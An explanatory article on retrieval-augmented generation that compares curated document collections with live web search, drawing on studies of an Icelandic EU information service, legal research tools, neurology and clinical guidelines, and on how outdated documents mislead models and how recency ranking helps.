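# Combining a curated knowledge base with live web search in retrieval-augmented generation

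## The two kinds of source a language model can consult

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents for each question, and a language model answers from them rather than from its training alone. The documents can come from a curated corpus, a fixed collection that people chose and checked before letting the system use it, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines or a council's leaflets. They can also come from live web search, where the system queries a search engine when the user asks and gives the model the resulting pages. Many services use both.

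A model needs outside documents because its training data ends on some date, called the knowledge cutoff. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a cutoff of 31 August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a cutoff of January 2025. When the paper came out in October 2026, both models' training data was more than a year out of date.

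Besides news, models lack material that never reached their training data, such as a client's files or a product catalogue, and they tend to invent answers about it, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A model can in principle be trained further on the new material (fine-tuning), but this requires its internal weights, which sellers of commercial models usually keep to themselves. Fine-tuning also costs more as the amount of data grows, and it can damage abilities the model already had. Retrieval instead supplies the material as input, without changing the model.

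### Answering from a fixed corpus

Suppose a town council puts its leaflets into such a system, and a resident asks what it costs to have an old sofa taken away. Most of the work happens before the question arrives. A program splits the leaflets into passages, because a whole leaflet covers too many subjects to match one question closely. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split the December 2018 English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name. A passage must be long enough to make sense alone but short enough to match a specific question. A cut in the wrong place can separate a price from the line saying what it is for, and letting neighbouring passages overlap reduces that risk.

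An encoder, itself a small language model, then turns each passage into a vector: a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the question comes in, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system scores each passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

s(x, z) = q(x) · d(z)

Here x is the question, z a passage, and q(x) and d(z) their vectors. The result is the passage's relevance score, and the system fetches the passages that score highest. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, give the example of a query about "financial earnings" that finds a passage about "quarterly revenue". Similarly, a search for "old sofa" can find a passage about "bulky waste", which a plain keyword search would miss. Keyword search takes little compute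 and still does well on exact names and terms, so many systems run both. Some add a reranker, a slower component that reads the question together with each fetched passage and reorders the list, and the system keeps the best three to five.

The model then receives the passages along with the question and writes the answer. In the original version by Lewis and colleagues the relevance scores carried straight through to the wording:

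P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The probability of an answer y is a weighted average over the top passages, and the weight P(z | x) rises with the relevance score. If a passage on sofas has a weight of 0.7 and makes "£20" 90% likely, and a passage on garden waste has a weight of 0.3 and makes it 10% likely, the probability of "£20" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Current systems more often put the best passages into the prompt together and let the model weigh them. Each passage keeps its document's title, so the answer can cite the leaflet.

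Neither formula contains a date or an author. A leaflet that the council replaced last spring scores about as high as its replacement, since the two use nearly the same words. The search also always returns the nearest passages, even when they are far from the query.

### Answering from the live web

With live web search, the system selects sources while the user waits. The model writes a query, perhaps the town's name with "bulky waste charge" and the year. Hu and colleagues list a wrong date in the query as one of the standard ways such systems fail. A search engine ranks pages by its operator's own criteria and returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The system opens some of the pages, removes menus and adverts, and adds the remaining text to the prompt with each page's address so that the model can cite it.

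The simplest systems retrieve once, at a point the designer fixed. In an agent, the model decides at run time whether to search, what to search for and how many times to search before answering.

How much of this a developer can see depends on the search tool. Companies that sell models also sell a built-in search, which is convenient, but the vendor chooses the pages and the form in which they reach the model. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative used by the delivery company DoorDash. DoorDash's own gateway sends the query to a search provider the developer chooses and returns extracts with their web addresses in one fixed format. Engineers can log and filter these extracts.

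The most important difference between a web page and a document in the corpus is who chose it and when. Someone at the council approved every leaflet before any resident asked a question. A page found by live search may be one the system has never fetched before, and nobody has approved it for this purpose.

### Currency, source quality and coverage

Currency is whether a source's information is true now. Source quality is whether the source deserves trust, judged by its authorship, editing, evidence and independence. Coverage is the share of questions that a source contains an answer to.

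In the sofa example, the council's three-year-old leaflet gives the price as £20, but an anonymous post on a neighbourhood forum this morning gives it as £35. The leaflet has high source quality, since a public body wrote it and is accountable for it, but its price may be out of date. The post may well be current, but a reader has no grounds for relying on it. A recent date doesn't guarantee current information, because the writer could have copied the figure from an old page, and old information isn't always outdated, since the telephone number in the leaflet could still be right. If the resident also asks whether the crew will carry the sofa down from the third floor, the problem is coverage, because neither text mentions stairs. That problem would remain even if the leaflet were new and the post signed.

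How quickly a source goes out of date depends on the question. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer should be expected to change, from within an hour to never. The chemical symbol for gold is not expected to change, while the name of the US president changes every few years. For 1,121 of the questions, the rate of change itself varies. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, changes by the hour during the Games and not at all between them. A language model assigned the labels, which matched human judgement 76% of the time on a sample of 240, so they are a reasonable guide but not a precise measurement. Even so, they show that a fixed rule such as "distrust anything over two years old" would reject good pages about gold and keep outdated ones about medals.

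### Where the two methods came from, and what the tests found

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues already presented easy updating as an advantage of RAG. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using Wikipedia as it stood at either date. With the matching year's Wikipedia, it got about 70% right. With the 2018 version it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 version only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Swapping the collection changed the answers without any retraining, which also means that an outdated collection produces outdated answers.

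Live search by a model goes back to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions through a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote extracts, which the program stored with each page's title and domain. It then wrote its answer from the stored extracts. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those of the people who had made the recordings. The questions came mostly from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model answers questions that need up-to-date information.

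Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, tested that directly. Their question set, FreshQA, has 600 questions of four types:

- answers that never change (which breed of dog Elizabeth II was famous for keeping);
- answers that change over several years (how many vehicle models Tesla offers);
- answers that change within a year or less (the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a board game prize);
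- questions with a false premise (in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play).

They ran 500 of these on 26 April 2023 and scored the responses in two ways. Relaxed scoring looks only at the main answer, while strict scoring fails a response for any false or outdated claim. Without search, no model scored above 32.0% on the strict measure, and larger models were not reliably better on fast-changing questions.

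They then searched Google for the exact text of each question and put the results into the prompt, each with its source, date, title and extract, sorted so that the newest was closest to the question. GPT-4's overall accuracy rose from 28.6% to 75.6%. It rose from 12.0% to 59.2% on fast-changing questions, from 4.0% to 77.6% on slow-changing ones, and by 30 points on never-changing ones. The number of results mattered more than their order. Accuracy was 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with fifteen, while shuffling the results lowered it by only two or three points. Strict scoring overstates the gain, because GPT-4 without search often refused to answer or opened with a warning about its knowledge cutoff. Under relaxed scoring, the gain was 31.4 points instead of 47.

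Later tests are harder or use newer models. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. Its core set of 111 includes only questions that several models failed on every one of 10 to 15 attempts, so low scores on it are partly a result of how the questions were chosen. Aboah Boateng and colleagues reran FreshQA on five models from 2024 and 2025, with relaxed scoring. Hu and colleagues took 144 questions on fast-changing subjects from three existing sets, 49 of them FreshQA questions that need more than one step of reasoning.

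| Test | Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, 500 questions, strict (Vu and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 28.6% | 75.6% |
| SealQA core set, 111 questions (Pham and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| FreshQA, 500 questions, relaxed (Aboah Boateng and colleagues) | Mean of five models | 56.4% | 72.6% |
| FreshQA, 49 fast-changing questions (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | 85.7% |
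| SealQA, 64 fast-changing questions (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 29.7% | 54.7% |

The rows do not show a trend, since the questions, their answers and the scoring differ. The 69.4% score without search seems high for questions that are supposed to need fresh information, probably because the test has aged. None of the 49 questions refers to 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data runs to August 2025, so it probably contained many of the answers. The reference answers also go out of date. Of the faulty ones that Hu and colleagues found, 76% were faulty because the true answer had changed since they were written.

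Search helped in every row of the table, but the benefit depends on the search engine. Over all 144 questions, GPT-5.4 got 48.6% right with no search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search. It did worse with the independent provider Tavily (41.0%) and with DuckDuckGo (36.1%) than with no search. A weaker open model, Qwen3.8-27B, got 16.7% without search and improved with every search engine. Mediocre search results can apparently displace knowledge that a strong model already has.

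### Why builders pair them

A curated corpus has high source quality because people vetted each document, but vetting also keeps it small and tends to leave it out of date. The open web has material on almost any subject, often from today, but nobody has vetted it. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared the two for an Icelandic public service in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* and called this a coverage–trust trade-off. The trade-off does not hold everywhere, since the open web doesn't cover a firm's private files. Searching also takes time and money. On FreshQA, built-in search raised GPT-4o's median response time from about 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and cost roughly $10 per thousand questions. Google charged $35 per thousand questions with its Gemini 2.5 models. A system that can answer settled questions from its own collection avoids most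 of this delay and expense.

Combining a curated corpus with web search helps only if the system notices when one of them has failed, and the relevance score is a poor way to detect this. For the question about the stairs, the system would still retrieve the nearest leaflet in the corpus. Some methods try to catch such failures. Corrective RAG (2024), for example, searches the web when the retrieved documents look irrelevant. For the price of the sofa, the builder of the council's system hopes that a search will find the council's current price page, which is both official and recent. If the search finds only the forum post, the model has two prices and needs some way to choose between them.

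## Curated retrieval and web search compared on the same questions

Researchers can measure what a curated corpus loses in coverage and what the web loses in source quality only if they test both on the same questions and have people check the sources as well as the answers. Einarsson and colleagues did this in 2026 for Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. Comparisons in law and medicine only partly agree with their results.

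### The Icelandic study

Evrópuvefur opened in 2011, while Iceland was applying to join the EU. By 2013, its editors had approved 742 answers from 87 contributors. Iceland then suspended its accession talks, and the service was mostly inactive until 2026, when parliament approved a referendum for 29 August on whether to resume the talks. The university prepared to reopen the service with a language model writing the answers, and the researchers tested two ways of generating them before the launch.

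In the corpus mode, the system fetched the closest matches from roughly 670 articles about the EU, none updated since 2013, and one of Google's Gemini models answered from those matches. The prompt told the model not to make up facts, and to say so if the articles did not contain enough information. In the web mode, Gemini wrote its own search queries and cited the pages it found. Its prompt asked it to prefer official and other reputable sites to blogs and opinion columns.

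The service had no users yet, so the researchers had to generate the questions. They started from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking project on the referendum that collects parliamentary speeches, media reports and checked claims. They grouped its passages by theme and had Gemini write questions from a varied selection of them. After they removed near-duplicates, 287 questions remained. The largest groups were about positions in the debate (83) and policy reasoning (67). Others dealt with history, common misconceptions, comparisons with countries such as Norway, and the referendum itself.

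Answering every question in both modes produced 574 answers. Over about eight weeks, five reviewers evaluated 449 of them, 262 from the corpus mode and 187 from the web mode. Some answers had more than one reviewer, which brought the total to 551 evaluations. The reviewers gave each answer a yes or no on seven criteria: whether it answered the question, was factually accurate, used relevant sources, contained no invented claims, kept to a suitable scope, read well in Icelandic, and could be published with minor edits.

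Reviewers could also flag individual sources they thought unfit to cite. They could flag a corpus article only as outdated, because editors had already approved it, but could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant.

### How often each mode answered

Web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for corpus answers. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers saw both answers, the web mode alone answered 82 and the corpus mode alone answered 8. The share the corpus left unanswered ranged from 31% for questions about the referendum itself to 59% for positions in the debate. It was 55% even for historical context, where an archive might be expected to do better.

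When Evrópuvefur's articles lacked the needed material, the answer usually included a statement to that effect. Of the corpus evaluations that failed this criterion, 87% were of answers with such a statement. For a public service, that is much better than a confident guess. The web mode had few failures, and they were more varied. In one, the model returned its search notes instead of an answer, and in another it discussed only fisheries when asked about safeguarding all the nation's resources.

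An answer that only reports a gap in the corpus also tends to fail on accuracy, scope and publishability, which lowers all of the corpus mode's scores. Einarsson and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the evaluations where the reviewer agreed that the question had been answered (159 for the corpus and 204 for the web).

| Criterion | Corpus, all | Web, all | Corpus, answered only | Web, answered only |
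|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

The two modes are about equally accurate on the questions they answer, and the four-point gap could easily be chance at this sample size. The corpus answers are more often publishable, and reviewers more often judged their sources relevant (78% against 65%).

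The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the corpus gives better answers whenever it gives one. The questions that a 2013 archive can still answer are probably more settled and so easier for any system, while the web group includes many questions on which the corpus failed. It would be fairer to compare only the questions that both modes answered. Einarsson and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

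### The sources behind the answers

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined (65 of 187) and in 6% of the corpus answers (16 of 262). These rates are not directly comparable as measures of source quality, because reviewers could not flag corpus articles as untrustworthy or web pages as outdated.

Reviewers flagged web pages 110 times, 87 for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The web answers cited 5.8 sources each on average, and reviewers flagged about 10% of these citations, so an answer with a flagged source usually had several unflagged ones too.

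Most flags came with a written comment. For web pages, the most common complaints were that the outlet was partisan (17 comments), that the page was an opinion piece (16), and that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available (15). In these comments, reviewers usually objected that a page was the wrong kind of source for a factual claim, and rarely that it was false. One reviewer noted that a page they had flagged elsewhere was fine in an answer describing what people were saying in the debate. Whether a source is good enough therefore depends partly on the claim it supports, and a fixed rating for each website would not account for this.

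Reviewers also flagged citations to some websites more often than others. The web mode cited esbvaktin.is most often, 84 times, and reviewers flagged 10% of those citations. They flagged 27% of citations to a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership and more than half of those to one tabloid-style site.

An editor apparently could not have reliably spotted the answers with bad sources just by reading them. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%), and the differences in scope (90% against 95%), language (73% against 83%) and freedom from invented claims (84% against 92%) were not statistically significant. However, answers with a flagged source scored lower on all four measures, and the groups are small, so there may be a weak link that the study could not detect.

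Reviewers judged the flagged answers publishable much less often, 47% against 81%. Einarsson and colleagues take this as a sign that an overall editorial judgement catches part of the problem. But reviewers scored each answer and flagged its sources in the same pass, so they may have marked an answer down because they had just found a bad source in it.

Flags don't show when a good source is missing. Across all 287 web answers, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. The prompt's list of preferred sites doesn't explain the gap. The list left out RÚV, but in a separate experiment with the same questions, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. That experiment took place a few days apart from the main run and collected the citations in a different format. If such small changes can determine whether RÚV is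 cited, the exact mix of sources in this study is probably not a stable property of the model or of web search.

### How much weight the Icelandic results can bear

The reviewers were three master's students, a doctoral student and a bachelor's student, all in the social sciences and chosen for their knowledge of European affairs. They could see the sources, so they knew which mode had produced each answer. They may also have leaned towards the EU, which could have made them harder on outlets that oppose it. A 2024 survey provides some outside support for their judgement, as the Icelandic public rated several of the most flagged outlets among the least politically independent. However, the survey covers outlets rather than articles, and it doesn't always match the reviewers' flags. The news site Vísir rated well for independence but received eight flags, partly because it also publishes opinion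 pieces by members of the public.

Only 82 answers had a second reviewer. On those, reviewers agreed 66% of the time on whether the answer addressed the question and 63% of the time on whether it was publishable. Two reviewers each flagged a source in only six answers. A flag is therefore one person's opinion, and differences of about ten points between the modes are uncertain. Disagreement among reviewers can't easily explain the coverage gap, because the gap is more than 40 points and most of the failed corpus answers included a statement that material was missing.

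The gap may not be the same size for other services. The questions came from the 2026 debate and the articles from 2013, which must be close to the worst case for a curated corpus. Web search was also at a disadvantage, because Icelandic, with only about 370,000 speakers, has less good material online than English, and referendums attract partisan writing.

Einarsson and colleagues ran the two modes separately, so no answer drew on both the archive and a web search. This is the study's most important limit for anyone building a combined system, because it leaves open how a model would weigh an old vetted article against a new opinion piece, and whether combining the two sources would reduce the number of bad citations.

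The 179 questions with both answers reviewed allow a rough estimate of coverage. A system that always picked whichever mode had an answer would have covered only 8 more questions than web search alone, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The corpus would therefore add very little coverage here, but wherever it had the material, it would replace answers based on unvetted pages with answers based on vetted ones. For several web answers, reviewers noted that Evrópuvefur had a better article than the page the model cited. The researchers had deliberately left their own site off the list of preferred sources for the test, and they suggest adding it.

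Such a system would also need to detect when the corpus had failed. The obvious signal, the model's statement that the material is insufficient, appears too often. It was in 70% of all corpus answers, but reviewers judged only about half of all corpus answers to have failed to answer the question. Many acceptable answers must have included the statement, perhaps because they covered part of the question and said what was missing. A system that searched the web whenever the statement appeared would often do so for questions that the archive had already answered adequately.

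### Legal databases against ChatGPT

Lawyers have long relied on commercial databases of statutes and judgments, so legal research is a natural test of whether a vetted collection still has an advantage over web search. *VLAIR* (Vals AI, 2025) compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which searches the open web by default. Large US law firms supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers, and one question was dropped because of an error. Vals AI collected the responses in July 2025, and lawyers and law librarians scored them without knowing which product each came from.

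The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT on what Vals AI calls authoritativeness, meaning whether the answer cites relevant law that is still in force. ChatGPT scored higher on authoritativeness in only one category, questions that need the latest information.

One such question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Colorado's law had lapsed on 1 July 2025, just before the test. ChatGPT correctly found two states with a law in force, but cited an article about the subject instead of the laws. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado. The legal products did better on another recent matter, the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions. They answered correctly, while ChatGPT referred the user to the Federal Election Commission's website without trying to state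 the limits.

This looks like a milder form of the Icelandic pattern for currency and source quality, but without the coverage gap. Alexi reported that it could not find the right documents for 2 questions, and Midpage and ChatGPT each did so for 8. Counsel Stack and Midpage also gave no response to a few questions because of technical faults. A well-stocked legal database covers most of what a lawyer would ask about US law, and a large part of the same law is free on the web.

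There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 6-point difference. The products run on different models, so the databases may not be the cause of it. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were all absent. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The test is now well over a year old, so ChatGPT's search and citations may have changed considerably.

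### Medical guidelines against the open web

In medicine, answers can often be checked against an accepted clinical guideline. For *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote 130 questions from 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines. GPT-4o with a searchable store of those guidelines answered 87% correctly. A model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 with web search answered 67% correctly, and GPT-4o with no documents answered 60% correctly. The two retrieval systems used different models, and the store held exactly the guidelines behind the questions, so the 20-point gap between them is weak evidence about web search in general.

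A second study by the same neurology group fixed the first of these problems. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, put the 130 questions to three models sold by the AI search company Perplexity. Each model answered once with the whole web available and once with its search limited to two websites, the Academy's and that of its journals. Neurologists rated the answers without knowing which setup had produced them. With the limited search, the share of correct answers rose from 60% to 78% for the weakest model, from 80% to 88% for the middle one, and from 81% to 89% for the strongest.

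Because the model stayed the same, the gain must come from the change in sources. Poor pages hurt the weakest model most. When its answer cited at least one non-professional source, such as a news site, a blog or a general health portal, the odds of a higher rating were half as large. The effect was not significant for the strongest model. Better models may be better at ignoring bad pages, in which case the benefit of a curated collection would shrink as models improve. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

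In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (November 2026) ran a much larger comparison with current models. They generated 3,200 patient descriptions from 354 US monographs in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors with a separate article, or monograph, for each condition. Seven Gemini models proposed a diagnosis and a plan of care for each patient, and an AI grader judged whether the plan matched the monograph.

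The models did this with no documents, with results from a Google search, and with monographs from the library. For the library condition, the model read the list of titles and picked up to five. It then received either the full text or a condensed excerpt of each. Three of the seven models show the range of results:

| Model | No documents | Web search | Library, full text | Library, excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
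| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 71.6% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 77.0% | 82.1% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.9% | 82.9% | 88.1% | 90.5% |

Web search added only 0.8 points on average across the seven models, and the library added more in every case shown. The results depended heavily on how the text reached the model. A full monograph covers many kinds of patients, and the advice for other patients seems to distract the models, especially the smallest one.

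Retrieval also sometimes missed the right document when it was in the library. When the newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked titles, it chose the right monograph for 97% of the cases about treatment, where the condition is usually known or suspected. For cases where the patient had symptoms but no diagnosis yet, the figure was only 56%. A user cannot tell this kind of failure from a gap in the corpus.

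Most surprisingly, a reference work whose editors keep it up to date can apparently be better than the web for fresh information, which was the web's clearest advantage in Iceland and in the legal test. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 further cases about advice that had changed between the December 2025 and September 2026 editions. Without documents, the models followed the new advice 70.9% of the time on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 points and the revised monograph by 15, while the old edition lowered it. The comparison somewhat favors the monograph, because in this part of the study the researchers gave the model the correct one rather than having the model find it.

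Other parts of the design favour the library as well. The grader compared plans with the monograph, so a plan based on a different but respectable guideline could lose marks. The grader agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 plans, but the researchers had tuned it on those same plans, and the physicians were confirming or correcting its earlier ratings. The models searched the web only once per case, whereas an agent could have searched again. Google's researchers also tested only Google's models.

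### Where the questions come from

The comparisons disagree most about coverage, and I think the origin of the questions explains much of the disagreement.

The medical questions came from the documents in the curated collection, so it was certain to contain every answer. The Icelandic questions came from a current debate, but the archive had stopped growing thirteen years earlier.

Outside law and medicine, *From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that searched the public web with a prototype in which publishers run their own search over their documents. On trivia questions based on Wikipedia, both got about 86% right. On questions about a single fact in a company's financial filings, the prototype got 79% right and web search got 19%.

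Most of that difference arose because web search found a different figure from the one the test expected, not because it failed to find information. The web often holds several defensible figures for the same quantity, such as a company's profit under standard accounting rules and an adjusted profit, or an original filing and a later correction. The test accepted only the figure in its own collection, but a user who had not specified which figure they wanted might have been equally happy with either.

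The legal test is the closest of these to neutral, because practising law firms wrote the questions without reference to any vendor's database. It also had the smallest differences. The curated products matched web search on accuracy and scored 6 points higher on citation quality.

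## How a curated corpus goes out of date, and how to keep it current

A curated corpus goes out of date when editors add a new version of a document but leave the old one in, or when the facts change and nobody updates the collection, as happened to the Icelandic archive after 2013. Either way, the corpus contains a stale entry, a document that was correct when written but no longer is. Most published remedies deal with the first case, where old and new versions sit side by side. The second is harder to catch because nothing in the collection shows that an entry has expired.

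### Two versions of one rule

Suppose the council uploads a new leaflet that lists sofa collection at £35 and forgets to delete the old one, which lists it at £20. The two leaflets get almost the same relevance score, because the resident's question contains no price. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days".

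A close match between a new passage and a stored one doesn't reliably show that the new one should replace it. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured the similarity of 98 pairs of statements. Pairs that stated the same fact in different words averaged 0.800, where 1 means identical. Pairs that contradicted each other averaged 0.812, because changing one figure in a sentence alters it less than rewording it does. No similarity threshold worked well. Even at the best one, a third of the pairs that the system would have treated as restatements were something else. Yadav sells a competing method and had only 22 contradictory pairs, so the small difference between the averages means little, but the scores clearly overlap.

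*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often search ranks an outdated fact first. It uses 892 facts from the public database Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The system stores every version of a fact as a sentence, and each question asks for the current one. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and keyword search 59%. Each fact had about two versions, so picking one at random would have worked about as well.

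Murshed then tried two fixes. One re-sorted the best matches from newest to oldest, and the other replaced the old statement whenever a new one about the same fact arrived. Two models answered using the top five statements, with and without the year shown beside each statement.

| What the system did | Current version ranked first | Qwen2.5 14B, no years | GLM-4.6, no years | Qwen2.5 14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
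|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all versions, ranked by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Kept all versions, newest of the best matches first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Overwrote old versions | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Re-sorting doubled the share of questions with the right statement on top, but Qwen's answers got much worse. The old statement was still among the five, and without years, nothing indicated to the model that the order was meaningful. When Murshed reversed the order of the same statements, Qwen gained 13.9 points instead of losing 22.9. So a builder who checks only whether the right document comes first can make the answers worse without noticing.

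Showing the year fixed nearly all of this, with almost no downside. Overwriting also worked, but only if the system could tell that two statements were about the same fact. This is easy when both contain the person's full name. When later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", exact name matching ranked the current version first for only 16.9% of questions. Matching partial names to a list of full ones raised that to 71.4%. Even perfect recognition would have reached only 82.7%, because short names also make the search itself harder.

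### What a model does with a stale entry

If the search returns only the old leaflet, the model has only its training to check it against. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied this case with 317 reversals, or questions whose official answer has changed, of which 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. A well-known reversal came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies. For each question, the researchers used dated official sources to write two short documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer.

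They wanted to count only the errors that retrieval causes, so they first asked each model the questions with no documents and kept the ones it got right. Their measure, the poisoning rate, is

P = (questions in E that the model gets wrong after reading the outdated document) / (all questions in E)

where E is the set of questions the model answered correctly on its own. If a model gets 50 questions right unaided and then gets 15 of those wrong with the outdated document in front of it, its poisoning rate is 30%.

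On the medical questions, one outdated document with no instruction about how to use it produced a poisoning rate of 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5 7B. Adding the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation" raised the rates to 66% and 75%. For each model, 19 more answers became wrong and none improved. Builders often write such instructions to stop a model from relying on its old training data.

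With the instruction in place, the rates for four models across the four subjects ranged from 17% to 91%:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer from outdated documents, and neither was OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject. A single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

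The higher figures partly measure how well models follow instructions, because the prompt told them to follow the document. The errors in those cases come from combining that instruction with a stale corpus. The 30% and 37% figures are a better guide to what models do without such an instruction, though they come from two small models released in 2024. The documents were also only a sentence long, with a year and a recommended approach. A real web page or leaflet might contain other clues to its age, or might be more persuasive because it gives reasons.

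Labeling the outdated document "most current", with no instruction to follow it, also raised Qwen's poisoning rate from 37% to 61%, but Llama's rate barely changed.

Current documents help models, so making models trust documents less would be the wrong fix. When the researchers gave the models the current medical document instead, no correct answer turned wrong, and the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong unaided. Without documents, GPT-4o, for example, got all 33 long-settled medical reversals right, but only 76% of the 87 recent ones. The models follow whichever version the system gives them, so a blanket warning against retrieved text would probably also prevent some of these corrections.

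Asking the model whether a document is out of date isn't enough either. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When it was then told to answer questions by following the document, it still answered 35 of 53 wrong, even though it had labelled those documents superseded.

### Publication dates and validity intervals

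A publication date records when someone wrote a document. A validity interval is the period during which its content holds, for example from 1 April 2023 to 31 March 2026. Content can stay valid long after publication, so the telephone number in an old council leaflet may still be right.

Ahmed and colleagues tested which of these a model can use. They took 50 reversals where official sources show exactly when the old rule ended. Each model saw the same old document, question, and two possible answers twice, once with the question dated before the rule ended and once with it dated after. A model that understood the situation would choose the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

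One version of the prompt contained only the dates. Two others also included when the old rule stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table. The figures below are the share of answers that followed the old rule while it was valid minus the share that did so after it ended. A model that always switched correctly would score 100 points, and one that ignored the date would score zero.

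| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The two large models switched almost every time when the prompt stated the end of a document's validity, but hardly ever when it contained only dates. The small models improved much less, so builders using them would do better to remove expired documents before they reach the model.

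Dates alone did poorly because nothing in that prompt showed that the rule had ended, so the model could only have known it from training. Years helped so much in Murshed's test because the prompt contained both the old and the new statement, and the model only had to pick the later one. Dates are enough when both versions reach the model, but if the newer one is missing, somebody has to have recorded that the old one expired, because its date alone tells the model almost nothing about that.

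The researchers also checked that the large models were using the question date. When they copied the internal values a model had computed at that date from one prompt into the other, the model's preferred answer shifted accordingly. Copying the values at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. The test used 20 reversals per model, chosen because the model already handled them correctly, so the result helps explain the models' correct answers but doesn't measure how often they give them.

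### Ranking newer documents higher

If the corpus contains both versions, a reranker can try to put the newer one on top before the model reads anything. The one that Ahmed and colleagues built takes the four closest matches and gives each a new score:

new score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + bonus

Similarity is how closely the document matches the question. Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the collection gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The bonus is 0.1 if the text contains explicit wording about one document superseding another, and 0 otherwise.

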